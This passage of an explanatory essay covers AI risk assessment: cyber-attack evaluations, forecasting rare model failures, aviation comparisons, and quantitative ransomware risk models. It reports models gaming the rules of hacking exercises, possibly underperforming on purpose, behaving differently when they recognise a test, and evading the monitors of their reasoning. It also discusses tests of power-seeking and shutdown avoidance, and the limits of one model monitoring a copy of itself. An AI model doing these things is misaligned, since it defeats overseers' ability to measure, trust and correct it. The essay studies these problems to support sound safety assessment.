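The number of attempts may change when a new model appears. At $168 a run, a criminal with $10,000 could attempt attacks on about 60 networks the size of Zero Energy. AISI's results show that this kind of attack has become cheap, but they can't show how many criminals will pay for one or how many will get past the safeguards on the public model.

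Defenders could matter just as much. Suppose an attack takes GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours, and a security team has a 20% chance of noticing and stopping it in any given hour. Only about 3% of attacks would then succeed, compared with 73% if the hourly chance were 2% (both detection rates are invented). The model solved the range every time it tried, which is compatible with either success rate.

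Testers can build some defences into a test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes challenges on evading detection, in which Astra's success rate was 52%, about the same as Sol's. A future version of Zero Energy could also include a security team. Neither would show how companies will change their defences after reading the results. Haigh has already urged companies to fix weaknesses within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot monitor. If enough companies do so, publishing the result will have made it a worse guide to the real success rate.

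### What a clean test can miss

A few runs can be enough to show that a model can do something, because a single success proves it. Showing that a model almost never does something takes far more runs. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%. At that rate, a model used a million times would fail about 30,000 times.

To support a rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions. For a long task like Zero Energy, it would take about $500 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

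Testers can use fewer runs by concentrating on situations in which failures are most likely, as AISI did, but to estimate an overall failure rate they then need to know how common those situations are. OpenAI's simulation had a much larger sample, but even if Astra had received no serious flags in all 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on its rate of serious failures would have been about one in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to 55 serious failures a day.

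*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from each query. A model that usually refuses a request for instructions to make chlorine gas might answer it once in 10,000 attempts. This chance is called the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. For one specific answer, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

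Two queries that the model refused may therefore carry very different risks. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include queries with even higher ones. The method measures how quickly the highest probabilities rise as a small sample grows, then extrapolates that trend to larger deployments.

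Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln Q(n))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations, suggests that the highest scores will often fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The testers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in their sample, then use the line to predict Q(n) for a larger n. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same fraction.

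Suppose that the threshold is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. The logarithm, to base 10, has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk to two-thirds of its former size. Repeating that step gives the forecasts below. (The measurements are invented, and the full method would use ten points rather than two.)

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
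|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A small test would almost certainly have produced only refusals, but the trend suggests that someone in a large deployment will find a query that often works. The forecasts are sensitive to the measurements. If the second figure had been one in 32,000, all three forecasts would have been five to six times lower.

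### How far the forecasts have been checked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, that share rose to 86%. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in absolute terms was still below two percentage points.

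Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might release a model based on one. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ten, did so 72% of the time.

The researchers also tried the method on undesirable choices by a model. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's parameters elsewhere, and generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for the model. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where none of the instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. The researchers point out that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do in a more open-ended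 setting.

All these forecasts covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the sample. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as many powers of ten as they tested. As with aircraft height errors, the curve may change shape where nobody has measurements.

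The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. This assumption fails when attackers see which requests fail and write better ones, or when ordinary users discover new uses for a model. A trial release could supply realistic queries, but only from its participants and only for the duration of the trial.

Testing agents this way is also expensive. At $168 a run, sampling 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $16.8 million. That is far less than the $500 million for a direct test and might be worth paying before a major release, but nobody has shown that the straight line holds for agents that work for 15 hours at a time.

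### Scores that mislead

A model may score too low because the testers did not give it enough time, computing power or suitable tools, and repeating the test under the same conditions won't correct this. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at its ranges, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the whole field appears to be progressing.

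AISI therefore treats its results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An attacker with a larger budget or better tools may get more out of the same model, so a model's failure on a capability test is weaker evidence than a success. But a developer would cite the failures to show that a model is safe.

Small samples can also make progress look clearer than it is. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for an earlier version. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 37% of the time. The newer version also solved an industrial control range that no model had solved before, which is better evidence of improvement.

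A test can also become too easy. In two of Irregular's sets of short hacking challenges, Sol had scored 94% and 85%, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, so those tests can no longer distinguish Astra from a much stronger model. On longer scenarios the scores were 59% and 27%, which leaves room to measure the next model. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, so harder tests may soon become too easy as well.

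Behavioural tests are also less reliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which AISI called the main limitation of its supply chain simulation. A model might behave well because it expects to be watched, or attack more freely because it has concluded that no real developer will be hurt. An assessor therefore can't treat 29.2% as an upper or lower bound on what Astra would do in the same situation outside the simulation.

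Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In another experiment, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still named AISI and identified one of its human operators.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a search for reasoning about how the model will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The written reasoning also may not reveal everything, since OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, though largely when testers had told them to.

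Cheating can distort a capability score. AISI examined five models on hacking exercises that had clear rules, and all five tried to get around them. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers have to decide whether a model that finds an answer by a forbidden shortcut has solved the exercise. Counting the shortcut as a success may credit the model with a skill it doesn't have, but counting it as a failure may understate the danger, because a real attacker has no rules to obey.

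That decision dominated METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. Its estimates ranged from 11 hours if cheating counts as failure to more than 270 hours if it counts as success. This one scoring choice produced a 25-fold range, wider than most intervals that account only for chance. Which figure is better for an assessor depends on the harm in question. A shortcut that exploits a flaw in the scoring program may be useless for attacking a bank, but breaking out of the test environment may be the skill the assessor is worried about.

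### What flight simulators have that AI tests lack

Aviation also relies on tests in artificial conditions. Test pilots fly a new design before any passengers do, and airlines train crews in simulators for emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air. The FAA requires a training simulator's responses to match measurements from the real aircraft within set tolerances. If the simulator pitches up faster than the aircraft at the same speed and control position, an engineer can detect and correct the difference.

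Simulators have misled people when nobody had properly compared them with real flights. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, the NTSB found that one of the airline's simulator exercises could have led pilots to overestimate the effects of wake turbulence. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not simulate a faulty sensor or the alarms it would set off. In both cases, investigators could compare the simulation with recordings from a real flight and find what was wrong with it.

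The real incidents of 2026 provide a limited version of this check for AI. AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing how models behave, and a simulation modelled on a known incident at least tests for something that can happen. Such a simulation may miss a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown, a problem AISI describes as open and urgent.

For common failures, developers could go further. Before a release, a developer could forecast how often agents will use a password nobody gave them, then count how often they do so in the first million real tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer can see whether a model is approaching an undesired behaviour and update the forecast with real queries. If such forecasts proved accurate for several models in a row, assessors would have reason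 to trust the method for somewhat rarer failures.

Even aircraft simulators have not always reproduced extreme conditions well. Until 2016, FAA standards did not require them to simulate a full stall accurately, because the standards focused on teaching pilots to recover before one developed. Engineers could fill this gap with data from flight tests, wind tunnels and accident records, but an AI developer can't deliberately cause a catastrophe to check whether a simulated one was realistic.

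## Combining the evidence in a risk model, and rules that need no likelihood

Records of past attacks, scores on hacking evaluations and expert opinions are different kinds of evidence, so an assessor needs a way to combine them. A risk model does this by breaking the path to harm into steps, giving each step a probability, and calculating the expected harm. Records of past attacks supply the probabilities for a world without capable AI. Evaluation scores indicate what a new AI model can do, and experts estimate how much those abilities would change the probability of each step.

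Murray and colleagues divide this work into six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and measures the harm in dollars per year.

### From a ransomware gang to an annual loss

The researchers first narrowed 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method to nine scenarios, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. In one scenario, a gang of about ten criminals with about $1 million rents ransomware from a larger group. The gang breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in their public-facing web software, copies their data, encrypts the originals, and hopes to collect an average ransom of about $100,000.

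In step two, the researchers turned their four factors for deliberate attacks into a formula:

expected annual harm = number of gangs × attempts per gang per year × probability of success × damage per success

The gang must complete every step in a chain to succeed. The researchers took these attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the third step of their own method, they gave each attack step a baseline probability, which assumes that AI gives criminals no real help.

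| What the gang must do | Baseline chance |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run its own code there | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Reach other machines | 65% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% |
| Get the victim to pay | About 30% |

Multiplying the first five gives a 10.9% chance that an attempt ends with encrypted data. Including the sixth gives a 3.3% chance that the gang also gets paid. (These products ignore any steps with a baseline of 85% or more, for which the researchers did not ask about AI's effect.)

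The baselines come from police, security companies and news reports, and an expert reviewed each model. The data can vary widely. Criminals who used LockBit, one of the ransomware services behind the scenario, received about $30,000 per payout in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group. In a survey by the security company Sophos, companies with revenue of $10–50 million reported an average payment of $330,000 in 2024. Failed attacks are even harder to count, because criminals rarely publicise them.

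Step four is choosing tests that indicate what the AI can do. The researchers looked at 24 hacking benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another language model for grading. They kept two. Cybench is the set of exercises from the earlier malware study, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests how well a model could pressure a victim into paying.

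In step five, experts estimate each factor again, this time assuming that the gang has an AI model able to solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range, and then revise them after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to do this for one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist.

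| Estimates | Source |
|---|---|
| Baselines for all nine scenarios | Published data and case studies, with expert review |
| AI's effect on ransomware attacks against small companies | Nine human experts and, separately, Claude |
| AI's effect in the other eight scenarios | Claude, with one human expert checking for implausible values |

Step six is a simulation in which a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and combines the values into an annual loss. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

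Suppose there are 100 gangs, each gang makes 50 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $500,000. At the baseline success rate, the expected loss is:

100 × 50 × 0.109 × $500,000 ≈ $273 million

If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the loss would rise by a factor of 1.2^4, or 2.07, to about $565 million. (Only the success rate comes from the study.) Several modest effects can therefore combine into a large one that no single evaluation would reveal.

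### What people and a language model estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest selected tasks in both benchmarks. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others.

The estimated loss fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude suggested in its written reasons that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises.

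For quantities such as damage, they used a curve whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage runs from $20,000 to $1 million, with $100,000 as the most likely value. The mean is about $237,000. If Claude raises the most likely value to $110,000 but gives a range of only $60,000 to $200,000, the mean falls to about $117,000. The model would then show AI halving the damage, although Claude had meant to estimate a slight increase. (These figures are invented.)

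In the small-company scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, were as much as 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than Claude's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

If Claude was similarly cautious in the other eight scenarios, human experts would have produced much higher totals for those too. But the higher totals wouldn't necessarily be right. One expert estimated a value for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

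### Networks and bands

The ransomware model is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed a broader network in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Their network includes defences and represents the conditions that together determine whether a cyber threat crosses a chosen limit, rather than following one gang through one attack.

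A network of this kind can update a risk estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. An attack would succeed 10% of the time with that skill and 1% without it, so the overall chance of success is 2.8%. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the skill pass, along with 30% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the skill rises to:

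(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

The chance of a successful attack rises to 4.9%. The analyst can trace that change to one test and ask how reliable the test is.

One drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. If a yes-or-no outcome depends on ten other yes-or-no conditions, its complete table needs 1,024 entries. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers responding to a defence and defenders then responding to the attackers, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in their later workshop paper.

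Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues ask for much less precision in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the result in a broad band. For the likelihood, they combine three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

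If the three probabilities are 90%, 1% and 0.1%, their product is about one in 110,000. An assessor would report the band containing this figure and the assumptions behind it. Bands that span powers of ten suit evidence that is accurate only to the nearest power of ten. But errors in the three probabilities still multiply, and bands are too coarse to show the value of a safeguard that cuts a risk by a third.

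### When one mistake affects every step

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain doesn't require the steps to be independent, only that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for estimates of that kind. But the errors in those estimates can still be correlated. A model that is better than expected at writing malware will probably also be better than expected at hiding it, so an expert who underestimates one skill is likely to underestimate the other.

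Suppose that an attack has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success if the AI is of little help and a 90% chance if it is very helpful. Experts think the two cases equally likely, so their average for each step is 60%. If AI's usefulness at one step reveals nothing about its usefulness at the next, the average chance of completing all five is:

0.6^5 ≈ 7.8%

If AI is either helpful at every step or at none, the average is:

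(0.3^5 + 0.9^5) ÷ 2 ≈ 29.6%

| | Usefulness varies separately at each step | Usefulness is the same at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a successful attack | 7.8% | 29.6% |
| Chance that attacks succeed more than half the time | 3% | 50% |

An analyst who treated the five uncertainties as independent would estimate a success rate almost four times too low. They would also consider a very dangerous model unlikely, although the experts had given it even odds.

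The ransomware simulation allows for some of this. It draws all its values from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's estimates stay together, and it ties each step to a benchmark score. It leaves out other links. For example, more gangs would probably attempt an attack that succeeded more often, but the simulation does not link the number of gangs to the success rate. Adding every possible link would be a lot of work, since ten factors form 45 pairs, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the strength of each link may be too uncertain to help.

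If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, perhaps because it deliberately performs badly, every estimate that relies on the evaluation scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such a failure would outweigh every other uncertainty in a risk model that included it.

### Harms the model leaves out

Nine scenarios can't cover all cybercrime, and many other risk models cover an even smaller part of their subject. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore suggested treating many current results as lower bounds. A lower bound can justify a safeguard if the known part of the risk already exceeds the safeguard's cost, but it can't show that a model is safe to release.

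The cyber results may not even be a lower bound. In the nine models, criminals have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities and defenders don't improve in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the missing scenarios lower the total. Without knowing which effect is larger, a reader can't treat the total as a lower or upper bound.

Unprecedented attacks are the hardest to include. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen today. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any AI effect still gives zero. An analyst has to invent an absolute number of attackers, with no baseline to constrain it. Most of the catastrophes that worry AI developers and governments also lack a baseline.

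Rare but enormous losses make the average loss hard to estimate, even in familiar scenarios. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $500,000 each and one costs $5 billion. The average cost is about $5.5 million, 11 times the usual cost. An analyst with records of 300 attacks would have a 74% chance of seeing no $5 billion loss, and in that case might reasonably report an average of $500,000.

Experts are supposed to allow for such cases when they estimate the average, but few people can do this by intuition. The damage curve also has a fixed upper limit, so the simulation never produces a larger loss. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a certain loss rather than the average. In this example, a one in 1,000 chance of losing $5 billion is more informative than an average of $5.5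 million, because almost no actual attack causes a loss near that average.

### Checking a model without a catastrophe

Researchers can check a model of an AI catastrophe in some ways even though they have no such events to compare it with. Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch false numbers, at least in a field with plenty of experience to draw on. But the test involved only one expert, and it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

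Analysts can also vary each input and see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of gangs barely affects a decision, they can stop arguing about that number. They can compare the answers of several experts, or of people and language models. But two sources can agree because they share a mistake, which is more of a concern when analysts use Claude to estimate the dangers of systems like itself.

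The strongest available checks compare part of a model with new data. Researchers could publish their model's prediction for a step before an uplift trial measures it. The ransomware results also imply that attacks per gang would rise enough for security companies to notice once AI could solve all of BountyBench. If AI reached that level and no rise appeared, the model would need revision. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI, defences and criminals' habits are all changing at once.

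These checks work best for common crimes. Accurate forecasts of ransomware losses would be a good reason to trust the ransomware model, but little reason to trust a model of a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, which involve different steps and people.

### What a model can show when nobody trusts the total

Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model can be useful even when its final number is unreliable. Building one forces analysts to state their assumptions and shows which steps they have no evidence for. Critics can then dispute a particular probability, which they can't do with a rating such as "moderate". Developers can list the assumptions and review the affected parts of the risk model when a stronger AI model appears or criminals adopt a new method.

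Different models may also lead to the same decision. Suppose one estimates annual losses at $10 million and another at $1 billion, but faster software repairs prevent more damage than staff training in both. A company that can afford only one of these measures can choose the repairs without deciding which estimate is right.

This is more plausible because a risk model multiplies its factors. If a safeguard halves the gang's chance of getting into a network, from 60% to 30%, the expected loss also halves, whatever the number of gangs or the damage per attack. Errors in those other factors don't change the proportional reduction. But the reduction may be much smaller if the gang has an easy alternative, such as buying stolen passwords.

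When Claude explained its ransomware estimates, it said that two barriers, dividing networks into isolated sections and storing backups offline, would remain valuable even against very capable AI. A company could ask its security staff whether they agree, and act on their answer without an estimate of national ransomware losses.

The argument has limits. If every risk model omits the same route of attack, their agreement about safeguards will be misleading. And some decisions, such as whether an AI model is safe enough to release, depend on the total risk, not only on which safeguard would help most.

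### The single-failure rule

Some of these decisions in aviation do not rely on a small probability. The ATO treats a catastrophic effect as a high risk if a single failure or a common cause could produce it, however improbable the effect is.

In the ATO's example of a main and a backup computer that run the same software, an engineer who assumed independent failures would multiply the two computers' failure rates. At 10^-5 per hour each, the chance of losing both in the same hour would be 10^-10, well inside the lowest band. But the multiplication is invalid if a shared bug can make both computers fail. Under the rule, the assessor only has to find out whether the computers share the software, not estimate how often such a bug will appear.

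The FAA's design standards for large aircraft do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, but this rule still depends on someone rating the severity correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major", so the rule did not apply to MCAS, even though a single faulty sensor could activate it.

AI developers could apply similar reasoning to their safeguards. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, it should not multiply their failure rates or count them as two independent defences, because the copies share their flaws. It could require a monitor built on a different model, human review of the riskiest actions, or limits on what the monitored model can access. An assessor can check for these measures without estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe.

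If a rule against common causes of failure counted every shared feature as a common cause, almost no AI system would satisfy it. Different models may learn from much of the same data, and the same employees may configure every safeguard. Aviation engineers can often identify the part that two systems share, but AI developers would first have to agree on which similarities matter.

### Capability thresholds and what they cost

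Capability thresholds also don't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A developer commits in advance to add particular safeguards to a model, or withhold it, if the model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers can check for the capability before release, even if nobody has ever used an AI model that way, and the developer doesn't need to guess how many people would try. A commitment made in advance is also harder to abandon quietly when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

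The main objection to capability thresholds is that a capability is a source of risk but doesn't show how large the risk is. A model available to 50 vetted companies and one that anybody can download may cross the same threshold, but far more people could misuse the second. Two capabilities may also seem acceptable separately but be dangerous together.

Thresholds also involve judgements about likelihood. A developer who sets the limit at helping novices, and not at helping trained biologists, presumably has some view of how many of each might attempt an attack, even though that view isn't stated in the threshold.

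In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first state how much risk would be too much, for example by limiting how far an AI system may increase the probability of a certain amount of cybercrime damage. Companies would use that limit to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates would inform the decision but not settle it alone, though they could play a more direct part if they became more reliable.

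Suppose, using invented figures, that a government will accept no more than $100 million a year in added losses. In a risk model, AI able to solve one hacking task would add an estimated $10–80 million, and AI able to solve a harder one would add $50–400 million. A cautious developer could require stronger safeguards for any AI that solves the harder task. Testers could then check for that ability before each release, and nobody would have to recalculate the losses under commercial pressure. But if the risk model were wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold would be in the wrong place, so the developer would have to revisit it as evidence accumulated.

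This arrangement keeps the risk model partly because rules that ignore likelihood can't rank the risks they flag. If an air traffic facility has two common-cause hazards, one expected once in two billion operations and the other once in ten trillion, both are high risks under the ATO's rule. A manager with money to fix only one this year would want to know that the first is 5,000 times more likely. Similarly, a developer whose model crosses thresholds for both hacking and biology can't tell from the thresholds which risk should get more of its safety staff.

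Such rules also cannot measure how much a safeguard helps. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests lets through ten times as many as one that stops 99%, but the model has the same capabilities behind either filter, so it remains above the same threshold. A company may promise "sufficient" safeguards for models above the threshold, but it can't decide what is sufficient without considering how often the safeguards will fail.

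The ATO's example has the same difficulty. An engineer could remove the shared software by having a second team write a new program for the backup computer. But Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs often failed on the same inputs, so the second program might make the system a thousand times safer or only slightly safer. To find out which, the engineer would have to estimate how often the two programs fail together.
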